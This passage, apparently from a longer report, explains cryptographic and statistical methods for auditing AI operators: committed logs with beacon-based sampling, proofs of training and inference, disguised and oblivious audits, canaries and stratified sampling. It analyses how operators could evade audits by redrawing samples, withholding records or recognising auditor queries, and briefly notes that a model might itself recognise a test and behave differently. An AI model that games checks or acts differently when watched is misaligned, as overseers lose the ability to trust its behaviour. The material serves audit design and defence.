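A recent protocol, NoCherry, implements this procedure in working software. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff describe it in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026). They designed it mainly for private AI benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that their owners keep secret so that developers can't train on them. The owner wants to prove the quality of the questions by revealing a few. The steps would be the same for an operator with a log of a million interactions and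 an auditor who wants to read 1% of them.

The operator begins by fingerprinting each interaction. It hashes interaction i with SHA-256, a standard function whose output is 32 bytes long, to get h_i. It then picks the secret random number that a commitment requires, here called the salt s_i, and computes

c_i = SHA-256(tag || s_i || h_i),

where the tag is a fixed label showing what kind of object the hash describes.

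Next, the operator lists all the c_i in order and adds how many there are, the sampling rate, the selection method and a name for the audit. It also adds the number of the beacon's current round, which Karamuk and colleagues call the anchor. The operator signs the complete document with a private key, and the hash of the signed document, h_c, is its identifier.

The operator then sends the document to several servers at once. Independent organisations run these servers, which receive only the hashes, not the interactions. Each server records the arrival time by its own clock. The beacon, drand quicknet, issues a value every three seconds. If the anchor is round a, every server must use the value from round a + 2 for the draw. A server rejects any document that arrives less than one second before that round is due, so the operator has between two and five seconds after signing to reach them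 all.

Because the signed document contains an anchor, every server that accepts the document must use the same beacon round. The servers don't communicate, so if each used the next beacon value after the document arrived, a short network delay could lead two servers to use different values. The same log would then have two valid samples, and the operator could show the more favorable one.

Once the beacon issues its value, NoCherry computes the sample in one of two ways, both using HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message together with a key. In per-item mode, the beacon value is the key and the message consists of h_c and c_i, which gives each interaction its own number between 0 and 2^64 − 1. At a rate of 1%, the sample contains every interaction whose number falls in the lowest 1% of that range, so its size varies around 10,000, typically by about 100. In batch mode, the same inputs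 produce a single seed for a partial shuffle of the list, which picks exactly 10,000 interactions.

In batch mode, the exact formula for simple random sampling gives the detection probability. In per-item mode, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the sampling rate and k is the number of failures. The two probabilities are nearly equal when failures are a small share of the log, but they can differ more in small sets. With 100 items, 50 failures and a 1% rate, batch mode picks one item, which is a failure with probability 0.50. Per-item mode sometimes picks nothing, and its detection probability is 0.395.

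Each server then signs a receipt containing the document, the arrival time, the beacon value and the list of selected items. The operator hands over the selected interactions with their salts. The auditor hashes each one to confirm it matches the commitment, checks the signatures, confirms that the beacon value is genuine, recomputes the sample and checks that nothing is missing. These checks don't require contact with any server, so they still work after the servers have shut down.

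### Whom the auditor has to trust

Karamuk and colleagues state five assumptions. Three concern mathematics and two concern the organisations involved. None requires the operator to be honest.

| Assumption | Whom or what the auditor trusts | What an operator could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash | The hash function | Replace a record after the draw |
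| Nobody can forge a signature | The signature scheme | Present a fake receipt |
| Too few of the beacon's nodes collude to control its output | The organisations that run the beacon | Learn the draw before fixing the log |
| At least one required server reports the arrival time correctly, by a clock accurate to within a second | One of the servers, though the auditor need not know which | Fix the log after seeing the draw |
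| HMAC outputs look random if the operator fixed the inputs before the key existed | The keyed hash | Obtain a biased sample |

If a server's clock is slow by at most one second, a document's true arrival time is at most one second later than its recorded time. The server accepts a document only if its recorded time is more than one second before round a + 2, so the document must have arrived before that round. Nobody knew the beacon value then, provided that the beacon's operators had not colluded.

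A dishonest server could still accept a document after the draw and record an earlier time, and the receipt would not reveal it. The auditor therefore names the required servers beforehand and demands a receipt from each, so an operator would have to corrupt all of them to backdate a log. Karamuk and colleagues suggest that in later versions the operator should sign the beacon's value for the anchor round as well as the round's number. Since nobody knows that value beforehand, the signature would prove that the operator signed after the anchor round began. An outside timestamping service could prove that the document existed before the draw.

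The assumption about HMAC matters because a beacon value is too short to choose among all possible samples. Eastlake calculates that choosing a ten-person committee from 100 people requires about 44 random bits for every possible committee to have a chance. Choosing 10,000 interactions from a million would require about 80,800 bits, but NoCherry's beacon value has only 256, so most samples can never be drawn. This is harmless as long as nobody can distinguish HMAC's output from true randomness with any feasible amount of computing.

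Even if all five assumptions hold, the protocol proves only that the sample was drawn fairly from the records in the commitment, not that the log was complete.

### Shortening the commitment with a Merkle tree

NoCherry's commitment is about 67 bytes per item, which comes to 6.7 megabytes for 100,000 items and 67 megabytes for the log of a million interactions. The whole commitment must reach every server within a few seconds. ChatGPT's reported traffic in July 2025 was 18 billion messages a week, or about 107 million an hour. A commitment to one hour of those messages would be more than seven gigabytes.

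A Merkle tree reduces the records' fingerprints to a single hash. The operator arranges the fingerprints in order and hashes them in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. It then pairs and hashes the results in the same way until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record would change its fingerprint and every hash above it, including the root, so publishing the 32-byte root fixes the entire log.

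The operator proves that a record belongs to the tree by supplying the neighbouring hash at each level. In a log of eight records, the proof for the fifth consists of the hash of the sixth, the combined hash of the seventh and eighth, and the combined hash of the first four. The auditor hashes the fifth record, combines the result with each neighbour in turn and checks that the final hash matches the published root. A log of a million records has 20 levels, so each proof takes 640 bytes and a sample of 10,000 records needs about 6.4 megabytes of proofs. The proof also fixes the record's position, which matters because the random draw picks positions.

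Karamuk and colleagues leave a Merkle version of batch mode to future work. Batch mode suits a Merkle tree because choosing positions from a list requires only the root and the length of the list. In per-item mode, as they define it, each interaction's number depends on its own fingerprint, so a server that held only the root couldn't work out which interactions the draw had selected.

### Redrawing and abandoned draws

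An operator can commit to the same log several times. Reordering the records, changing the salts or adding one dummy record gives a different h_c and therefore a different sample. The operator can register five versions, wait for the beacon and publish only the receipt for the version whose sample looks best. The anchor doesn't prevent this, because all five versions can include the same one.

If one draw catches the operator with probability P, then g independent draws all catch it with probability P^g, and at least one lets it escape with probability 1 − P^g. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, a 10% sample of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, misses all the bad items with probability 0.35. Five hidden draws raise the operator's chance of escape to 0.88. If 50 items are bad, five draws raise it only from 0.0045 to 0.022, so redrawing helps the operator most when failures are rare. In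 the earlier log of a million interactions with 100 failures, ten hidden draws would raise the chance of getting a clean sample of 10,000 from 0.37 to about 0.99.

Redrawing is easier still if the operator produces the random value itself. Some protocols avoid an outside beacon by hashing the commitment and using the result as the seed, which is known as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The operator can then change something trivial, hash again and inspect the new sample immediately. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for spot-checking a language model's calculations, reports that each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds when the seed depends only on a short summary of the commitments. At that rate, an operator could expect to find a sample that avoids every failure in about two minutes, even if only one in 10,000 does. The paper concludes that the seed needs an external source. With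 an external beacon, each attempt must also go through the servers, which can record it.

NoCherry uses these records to prevent redrawing. Every commitment in a named audit carries the operator's public key, a stream name and a sequence number, and a server registers only one commitment for each combination of the three. The auditor fixes the name and the required servers in advance and accepts a commitment only if all of those servers signed receipts for it. One honest server is enough to enforce the rule, because it will sign for one version of the log and refuse the other four, which then can't collect a full set of receipts.

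An operator might still abandon a draw. The operator learns the selection as soon as the beacon issues its value, before the auditor has seen any receipt. If the selection looks bad, it can start again under a new name and say that one server failed to respond, which is believable because submissions do sometimes fail.

Karamuk and colleagues propose that, after the draw, the auditor directly ask every required server what it registered under the agreed name. If any server holds a commitment signed by the operator, the operator must complete the audit using that commitment or fail. The operator also fails if two different commitments appear under the same name. The operator may use a new name only if every required server answers and none has an entry under the old one.

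Under this rule, an honest operator whose server breaks down halfway through fails the audit and can't try again. Using a beacon round later than a + 2 would give slow submissions more time to arrive and make such failures less common.

An operator can register the same log under several names or several keys, since anyone can create a new key for free. The servers publish lists of the names registered under each key, so an auditor can use them to find extra attempts under the same key if the lists are complete. Attempts under a different key would not appear there. A regulator can deal with this by assigning each company one key and each month's log one name. A member of the public who reads a company's voluntary report has no such protection, because the company may have chosen the name after seeing several draws.

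### Why a missing record must count as a failure

After the draw, the operator can no longer replace a selected record, but it can refuse to show the record to the auditor. It might say the file was corrupted or the user had asked for its deletion. The auditor can see that the record is missing but can't tell why. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the overseer might assume the worst about the missing contents, as courts may do with destroyed evidence.

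If an auditor leaves missing records out of the calculation, the operator can improve the result by withholding failures. In the log with 100 failures, a sample of 10,000 contains one failure on average. If the operator withholds it, the auditor reports 9,999 clean readings and an upper bound of about 300 failures in the log, the same as for a complete sample with no failures. If the auditor counts the missing record as a failure, the upper bound rises to about 470. The operator would have got the same bound by revealing the record, so withholding it no longer improves the result, though it may still hide how serious the failure was.

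Karamuk and colleagues recommend this rule, and NoCherry does not mark an audit as verified while any selected item is missing. The rule also covers an operator that committed to a hash with no record behind it, because the operator will have no record to produce if the draw picks that hash.

Replacing a missing record with another random one would let the operator hide a failure by calling its record missing. Eastlake's method of skipping ineligible people works for a committee because the administrator doesn't gain from anyone's absence. NIST mentions unavailable items as a practical difficulty and suggests that the published procedure may have to provide for them in advance. One fair way would be to mark deleted records in the log before the draw, so that the operator can't decide afterwards which ones to call deleted.

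This rule penalizes honest operators who lose records by accident. If an operator has lost one record in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten missing records, and counting them as failures puts the upper bound at about 1,700 failures per million even if every other record is sound. If the roughly 1.7 million conversations that the publishers count as missing from the ChatGPT sample were all treated as failures, the sample could not support any claim that copying is rare.

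### Tests on three local servers

Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor with three servers on a local testbed and the live beacon. Without an anchor, the servers disagreed on the beacon round in 19 of 60 trials when the three arrivals were spread over one second, and in all 60 when they were spread over three seconds. In 208 of the 211 trials with a disagreement, the servers also selected different items.

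In 630 trials with an anchor, no two servers that accepted a submission disagreed. The servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, always for round a + 2. The acceptance rate was low largely because the researchers deliberately waited one to six seconds after choosing the anchor in 420 of the trials, and the servers correctly rejected submissions that arrived too late.

The other 210 trials better indicate how often an honest operator would succeed. When the operator's software took its anchor from the latest round shown by a public relay, the servers accepted only 70% of submissions, because the relay often lagged behind the beacon's schedule, and only 39 of 70 trials succeeded at all three servers. When the software also checked its own clock and used the later of the two rounds, acceptance rose to 97%, and 126 of 140 trials succeeded at all three. The failures occurred only when the arrivals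 were 2.5 or 3 seconds apart. An operator that had to complete a draw every hour under such conditions would still need a longer window.

The cryptography takes little computing time. For 100,000 items, a laptop took 200 milliseconds to create the salted hashes and 85 milliseconds to sign the commitment. Checking a receipt took 119 milliseconds in batch mode and 239 in per-item mode, and checking 10,000 revealed items took less than half a second. Paying people to review those items would cost far more than the computing.

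These experiments provide little evidence of how the system would perform on the open internet, because the researchers did not measure long-distance delays or clocks that drift apart. Nobody has yet used the current version in production. The researchers plan to use it first in a video benchmark run by several institutions, each of which would join by invitation and under a single identity.

### From a finished benchmark to a live log

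Unlike a benchmark, which is a finished set of questions, the log of a deployed AI system keeps growing, so the operator would have to commit to it in instalments. Until a record is committed, the operator can alter it without leaving a trace. Monthly commitments would therefore leave the operator up to a month to alter a record, and hourly commitments at most an hour.

NoCherry's sequence numbers suit this arrangement. Each hour's log would take the next number, and the auditor would expect 24 commitments a day and treat a gap as a failed audit. Dividing the log wouldn't weaken the check. In per-item mode, if the sampling rate p stays the same, the chance of finding at least one of k failures is still 1 − (1 − p)^k, regardless of which hours the failures occur in.

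The sampling rate would have to be much lower than the 10% in the researchers' example. NoCherry sets the rate in parts per million, so the lowest rate above zero is one in a million. At 18 billion messages a week, that would still select about 18,000 messages.

Quick draws would also make deletion less of a problem than it was in the ChatGPT case. If the draw came seconds after each commitment, the operator could copy the selected interactions into separate storage at once and let users delete the rest as usual. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an operator may keep those few copies when a user asks for their deletion. An auditor who found something alarming in the sample also could not search for similar cases among interactions that users had since deleted.

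### Checking a computation the same way

A fair draw from a fixed log shows what the operator recorded, but the recorded answers may not have come from the model the operator claims to run. To check this, researchers have applied commit-then-sample to the model's computations.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deals with a company that pays a provider to train a model further on the company's data. The provider might skip some of the work or insert a hidden behaviour. During training, the provider saves the model's state at regular intervals, and at the end it publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the saved states. A random value that appears afterwards determines which few intervals are checked. A committee reruns the training in each of those intervals and compares the resulting gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts the model, with those implied by the provider's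 saved state.

The comparison has to allow for small differences, because different chips round numbers differently. Su and colleagues measured how much honest runs varied across ten kinds of processor and used the results to set a tolerance. In the intervals they checked, their method detected every shortcut they tested, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch of training data. They estimate that for a run of a million steps, with the committee rerunning 25 of 500 intervals, the whole process takes 14.3% more computing than training without verification. If the provider cheated in 50 of the 500 intervals, the committee would rerun at least one of them with probability 0.93, but if it cheated in only one, the probability would be 0.05. The scheme also requires a majority of the committee to be honest.

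*ReplayAudit* (2026) also checks outsourced training and uses the same beacon as NoCherry, taking the first value after the provider seals its records. Its guarantee fails if the provider can choose among several seals after seeing the random values, which is the redrawing problem again.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's everyday answers. The provider commits to the activations, the intermediate values that a neural network computes on the way to an answer. The verifier then sends a random challenge that picks a path from one output value back to the input. At each step, the provider reveals the relevant activations and weights, and the verifier repeats that small part of the calculation. The provider has already committed to the weights of the model it advertises, so the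 activations of a very different model should fail the check.

Committing to the activations of Llama-2-7B, an openly available language model, took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof of the same computation took 388 seconds. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging activations for a wrong answer, and none succeeded on the language model. But if a provider alters just one value in a layer of N, a single path has only a 1/N chance of passing through it, which is about 0.0002 for a layer with 4,096 values. Checking more paths raises that chance but makes the proofs longer.

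In this scheme the verifier supplies the random challenge, so a third party can't tell afterwards whether the challenge was random or the two sides agreed on it. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure version without a live challenge as an open problem.

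## Tests the operator cannot tell from ordinary use

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram, to check how well Meta was keeping fraudulent ads off both platforms. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what looked fraudulent. Within a few months, the staff went four days without finding any. Reuters reported this from internal documents in December 2025, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025). Meta later built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

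Meta replied that this was not misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platforms. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the regulators were using their searches to judge all the others. Suppose the platforms carry 10,000 fraudulent ads and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the true number falls by only 5%, but the regulators' searches now find none.

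The regulators had chosen their own queries and judged the results themselves. Some researchers favour the same approach for AI systems, because an auditor who questions the system directly doesn't need the operator's log. But the operator must not be able to tell which answers the auditor will judge. The auditor can disguise its queries as ordinary use, or openly request many answers and hide which ones it reads.

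### What an operator can change after answering

Even an operator that answers every query honestly can change its system afterwards. In 2022, Yan and Zhang set out a framework for this problem called manipulation-proof auditing. The operator tells the auditor what family of models it uses, and the auditor sends queries and records the answers. Later, the operator may switch to any model in the family that gives the same answers to those queries. The auditor could catch any other switch by repeating the queries. The auditor wants to know how much the models that match the recorded answers can differ in the property under audit.

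Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, answered this for demographic parity, a fairness measure that compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. If a lender approves 60% of men and 54% of women, the gap is 0.06. Now suppose the lender's model is flexible enough to produce any combination of decisions. If the auditor has checked a share a of the men and a share b of the women, the gap can still vary over a range of width

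2 − (a + b).

The gap between men's and women's approval rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Auditing 10% of each group narrows that range only to 1.8, because the lender could still approve every unchecked man and reject every unchecked woman, or do the reverse, without changing any audited answer.

The formula depends only on how many people the auditor checked in each group, so no way of choosing them beats random sampling. Godinot and colleagues extended this conclusion to models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers and still predict well elsewhere, as many large models can. They ran experiments on three datasets, checking 10% of the cases in each. Simple linear models left the operator little room on the two larger datasets, while the most flexible models left a range of almost 2 on two of the three. The experiments did not include language models, which have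 far more capacity.

Random queries still measure the system accurately on the day of the audit. The theorem concerns what the operator can do later, and it assumes that the operator knows which answers it must preserve. If the operator can't tell the auditor's queries from anyone else's, any answer it changes might be one the auditor has recorded.

### Why the auditor's expectations must stay private

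An operator that recognises the auditor can lie during the audit. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study an operator that gives the auditor altered answers but leaves its service to everyone else unchanged. They point out that regulators currently have to announce their audits, which gives the operator time to prepare.

The auditor's defence is to know roughly what honest answers would look like. An auditor of a content filter, for example, might hold a set of posts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. It can then check whether the filter treats both groups equally and whether the filter's answers agree with the labels often enough to be believable.

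If the operator knows the labels and the required level of agreement with them, it can search for a set of answers that passes both the fairness check and the agreement check. At least one such set must exist, since otherwise the auditor could have declared the system unfair without asking it anything. The auditor therefore can't rely on a public dataset, however good its labels are.

A private dataset helps the auditor, but the operator can still hide some changes to the model. In experiments on photographs of celebrities and on American census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that an operator could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When they increased the audit from 100 queries to 5,000, the gap the operator could hide shrank towards zero on the task of detecting smiles. On the other tasks, the operator could still hide part of the gap even in the largest audits. Unmanipulated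 models also make mistakes on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate some disagreement with its labels, and the operator can hide its changes within that tolerance. Auditors of chatbots probably have to tolerate even more, because many questions have several acceptable answers.

### Asking first and demanding proof afterwards

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) disguise tests as ordinary use and then demand proof. They address companies that sell access to a language model and secretly cut costs or inflate bills. Such a company might run a smaller model than it advertises, calculate with less precise numbers, or charge for more tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) than the model produced.

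The operator first publishes a commitment to the model it advertises. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the logits, the scores the model gave to possible next tokens at each step. The auditor asks its questions as an ordinary customer would. It reveals who it is only after an answer arrives, and then demands a proof. By then the operator can't substitute scores from a better model, because the commitment has fixed the ones it used.

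The proof can't require the operator to reproduce the answer exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token early on may change the rest of the answer completely. Guo and colleagues therefore run the advertised model at full precision and force it to follow the tokens in the original answer. At each step, they compare its probabilities for the next token with those used to generate the original answer. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

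They tested this on the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps under honest operation, at 1.7% when they reduced the precision from 16 bits to 8, and at 11% when they substituted the version with 8 billion parameters. The operator proves the distances without revealing the model, and the auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps show a large distance.

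One answer is often too little evidence to detect a substituted model or lower precision. Guo and colleagues set a threshold that they estimate would flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. At that threshold, they caught at least 42% of the answers from a substituted model, but in one test only 1.3% of answers computed at lower precision.

Repeated audits make up for a weak test. In their main example, the operator cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the bad answers. Each audit then exposes the operator with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the chance that 3,000 audits expose it at least once is

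1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95.

As with sampling from a log, the service's total traffic makes no difference.

The example ignores false alarms. If one in 100,000 answers triggered a false alarm, an auditor who checked 3,000 answers a day would wrongly flag an honest operator about once a month. Guo and colleagues therefore tolerate up to three flagged answers a day. This lowers the chance of catching a cheating operator on any one day to about 35%, but the operator's chance of escaping detection for a month is still only about two in a million.

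Recording and committing to the scores slowed the service by at most 1%. Each proof, however, takes 400 to 900 times as long as the answer it checks. Producing 3,000 proofs a day would matter little to a company with a billion daily requests, but for one with a million, it would take more computing time than all the ordinary answers. The prototype also produces its proofs inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, so the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

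Passing this test shows that the advertised model produced the answer. If that model recommends a dangerous drug dose, it will still pass, so an auditor looking for failures also has to read the answers.

The guarantee assumes that the operator cheats on at least a tenth of requests, since cheating on fewer would save it little, and that it can't tell the auditor's requests from those of other customers. An operator that recognised every audit request could run the advertised model only for the auditor, and all its proofs would be genuine. The experiments don't test the second assumption. They used questions from three public collections of mathematics and trivia problems, which an operator could easily store.

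Instead of sending disguised queries, the auditor might be able to check answers that the operator has already given to ordinary customers. Since every answer comes with a commitment, a public random draw could select some of these answers, and the operator would have to prove them. The operator would have no auditor queries to recognise, but it would have to keep the scores behind every answer until the draw, at about one kilobyte per token for the largest open models.

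### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Another protocol, R²esPIR, works even when the operator knows an audit is under way. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) first shows how few answers an operator needs to alter if it knows which ones the auditor will read.

Suppose a regulator allows lenders a gap of at most 0.05 and tests one with 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. The lender's model approves 120 of the men and 108 of the women, which is 60% against 54%. The gap of 0.06 is too large by 0.01. Each rejected woman whom the lender reports as approved raises the women's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two altered answers are enough to pass. In general, the lender must alter at least

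(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, each alteration would move their rate by 0.025, and one would be enough.

The auditor can catch such alterations with canaries, test items mixed in with the others whose right answers it already knows. It can get those answers from people who label the items or, more usefully, by putting the same questions to the system earlier as an ordinary user. If the operator alters m of n answers, the auditor plants k canaries and each canary goes unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching the operator is

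1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

With two altered answers among 400, even 50 perfectly disguised canaries catch the lender only 22% of the time.

R²esPIR makes it harder for the operator to choose which answers to alter. The auditor and operator agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications. The operator runs its model on all of them and commits to the full table of answers. The auditor then reads only 400 of the answers, chosen at random, using private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one.

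In a simple version of the technique, the auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, one for each entry in the table. The number is 1 for the entry the auditor wants and 0 for all the others, but the operator can't tell which is which because they are encrypted. The encryption lets the operator calculate with the numbers without decrypting them, so it multiplies each entry by its encrypted number and adds up the results. Every unwanted entry contributes zero, so the total is an encrypted copy of the entry the auditor wanted, which only the auditor can decrypt. The operator processes every entry in the same way and learns nothing about which one the auditor chose.

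A lookup in a one-gigabyte table takes about 0.12 seconds. The auditor can also verify that the operator is using the table it committed to. The operator gets some protection because the auditor sees only 400 answers instead of 2,000.

### Does hiding the sample force more cheating?

Godinot and colleagues say that their protocol forces a deceptive operator to alter far more answers, which makes the operator easier to catch. The first claim is true if we count the alterations. A lender that doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will read has to reduce the gap across all 2,000. With 1,000 women in the set, lowering the gap by 0.01 takes ten alterations, instead of the two it would take if the lender knew which 400 would be read.

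But the chance of catching an operator with canaries depends on the share of answers it alters, and ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400. A lender that alters only ten answers has a gap of exactly 0.05 in the candidate set. The gap in a random sample will be above 0.05 about as often as below it, so the lender passes roughly half the time. If it accepts those odds, canaries are no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit. A sample of 400 is also too small to enforce the limit this precisely, because the lender would pass about 40% of the time without altering anything.

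A lender that wants better odds has to reduce the gap further, in case the draw goes against it. The paper's main theorem gives a safety margin of

√(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min),

where δ is the risk of failing that the operator will accept and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample. If the operator brings the gap in the candidate set down to the permitted gap minus this margin, it passes with probability at least 1 − δ.

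The proof shows that this many alterations are enough to pass, but its inequalities are conservative, so fewer will often be enough. A cheating operator can use the theorem to work out how many alterations will let it pass, but the auditor can't assume that every successful cheat made at least that many. To justify that assumption, Godinot and colleagues would have to prove that any operator making fewer alterations fails with probability greater than δ.

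Sometimes the theorem's target is impossible to reach. For the lender, with δ = 0.05 and 200 people in each group, the margin is 0.21. Subtracting it from the permitted gap of 0.05 gives a target of −0.16, and the size of a gap can't be negative.

The same problem affects the paper's experiments, which used credit card default records, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and HateDay, a collection of posts representing one day on Twitter. In each experiment, the permitted gap was half the model's true gap, the operator wanted an 80% chance of passing, and the auditor read half the candidate set. The table gives the number of alterations the paper assumes and the chance that 50 canaries catch them.

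| Data and groups compared | Alterations, known sample | Alterations, hidden sample | Caught, known sample | Caught, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 27 of 6,750 | 107 of 13,500 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 34 of 6,750 | 134 of 13,500 | 18% | 33% |
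| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the sample appears to nearly double the chance of detection in most rows because the paper assumes twice the share of answers is altered when the sample is hidden. It counts the alterations needed to erase the whole gap for the hidden sample, but only those needed to erase half for the known sample. The paper uses the whole gap because the theorem's margin is larger than the permitted gap in all seven rows, which puts the theorem's target out of reach.

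An operator doesn't have to make that many alterations. In the COMPAS comparison by race, the true gap is 0.164 and the permitted gap is 0.082. Under a standard normal approximation, with the most unfavourable assumption about sampling variation, the operator has an 80% chance of passing if it lowers the gap to about 0.065. That takes about 94 alterations instead of 156, and 50 canaries would detect them about 75% of the time. In this case, hiding the sample therefore raises the chance of detection from 68% to 75%, rather than to 90%.

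Detection is weakest on HateDay because the true gap is only 0.008 and the smaller language group makes up 8% of the data. Altering 26 of 36,450 answers removes the gap. Canaries, like a random sample of a log, easily miss such rare events, so the auditor would need more than 5,000 of them to catch this change with 95% probability. This assumes that the operator fails to recognise 80% of the canaries, as the paper's figures imply.

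A hidden sample is more useful when each alteration requires effort from the operator, for instance if an expert has to write a better answer by hand. Correcting 2,000 answers is then five times as much work as correcting 400. But the operator knows the whole candidate set, so it could run a more careful model on that set than it offers to customers. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that good results on an unrepresentative candidate set may be weak evidence of how the system behaves elsewhere.

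Canaries can expose a special model if the auditor has already put the same questions to the public service, again disguised as an ordinary user. This comparison is easiest with a system that always gives the same answer to the same question. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so the auditor would have to look for a consistent difference across many canaries.

### Whether an auditor can avoid recognition

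An operator might recognise a disguised audit in many ways. New accounts will stand out if they pay with the same card, send queries at regular intervals or phrase every request like an exam question. To avoid this, an auditor can recruit volunteers who already use the service and spread the queries across their accounts over several weeks. Even if the law requires notice of an audit, the notice doesn't have to include the accounts or the questions.

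An imperfect disguise can still work. Suppose the operator in Guo and colleagues' example recognises 80% of the 3,000 audits and behaves honestly in those. The auditor still has a 0.45 probability of catching it with the other 600, and making five times as many audits brings the probability back to 0.95. This works only if the operator recognises audits independently. If it can identify every account from a single clue, such as a shared payment card, more audits from those accounts won't help. The disguise is harder to maintain under IMMACULATE because the auditor reveals itself every time it demands a proof and may have to retire the account afterwards.

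An operator that serves everyone who might be an auditor honestly must do the same for ordinary customers who look similar, which limits how much it can cheat. If the auditor's queries resemble a fifth of normal traffic, the operator has to serve that whole fifth honestly or risk being caught.

Hiding from the operator may not be enough, because the model itself might recognise a test and behave differently.

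### Invented queries and real use

An auditor who writes its own queries measures the failure rate on those queries, which may differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of medical questions and on no others. If 20% of the auditor's questions are medical, it will find a failure rate of about 0.4%. If only 1% of users' questions are medical, the true rate is 0.02%, twenty times lower.

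The auditor can correct for this by weighting each topic by its share of real traffic, but it usually depends on the operator for those shares. It also can't correct for topics it never thought to ask about. Long tasks are even harder to imitate, because an agent may work for hours with a customer's files and with instructions built up over many earlier exchanges.

Using real queries would make tests harder for the operator to recognize. Volunteers could donate their conversations, but they may not use the system the way other people do. An auditor with access to a committed log could instead resend a random sample of past requests from ordinary accounts and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. If the recorded answers were consistently better, the operator might have altered them before committing to the log, or the system might have changed since. The auditor would need permission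 to reuse what people had typed, and would have to remove names without making the requests look artificial. Some requests can't safely be repeated, such as telling an agent to send an email or pay a bill.

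## Aiming the sample at likely failures

When failures are rare, an auditor who samples interactions at random spends almost all the reading time on sound ones. In a log of a million interactions with 100 failures, a random sample of 10,000 contains one failure on average. Supporters of targeted sampling consider this wasteful when the auditor has some idea where failures occur. They would sample those areas more heavily and then correct the estimates for the unequal sampling rates.

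The waste grows as failures become rarer. Suppose a regulator tolerates at most one failure in 100,000 interactions. By the rule of three, a random sample with no failures supports that bound only if it contains about 300,000 interactions. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person 25,000 hours. Measuring such a rate precisely takes an even larger sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of one in a million requires ten million samples.

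### Different rates for different groups

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of the million interactions as risky, and these contain 80 of the 100 failures. The auditor reads 500 flagged interactions and 9,500 of the other 990,000, which is 5% of the first group and 0.96% of the second. The chance of missing every failure is about

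0.95^80 × 0.9904^20 ≈ 0.014,

so the detection probability rises from 0.63 to about 0.99 with no extra reading.

The share of failures in this sample is misleading, however. The auditor expects to find about 4.2 failures in 10,000 readings, while the log contains one per 10,000. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general warning that a plain average over deliberately chosen items is biased. To correct it, the auditor scales up each group's result separately:

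estimated failures = sum over groups of (N_h × f_h / m_h),

where N_h is the number of interactions in group h, m_h is the number the auditor reads and f_h is the number of failures among them. Each failure in the flagged group counts as 20, and each failure elsewhere counts as about 104.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this kind of estimate is right on average for any grouping, provided the auditor reads at least one item from every group. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The noise can be large. An auditor who finds four flagged failures and none elsewhere estimates 80 failures in the log, but finding a single failure outside the flagged group as well would raise the estimate to 184. A reviewer who wrongly marks a sound interaction there as a failure would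 also add 104.

The best division of the readings depends on how much the results vary within each group. *TS-Neyman* (2026) restates the classical rule, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. To minimise the variance of the estimate, the auditor makes m_h proportional to

N_h × S_h,

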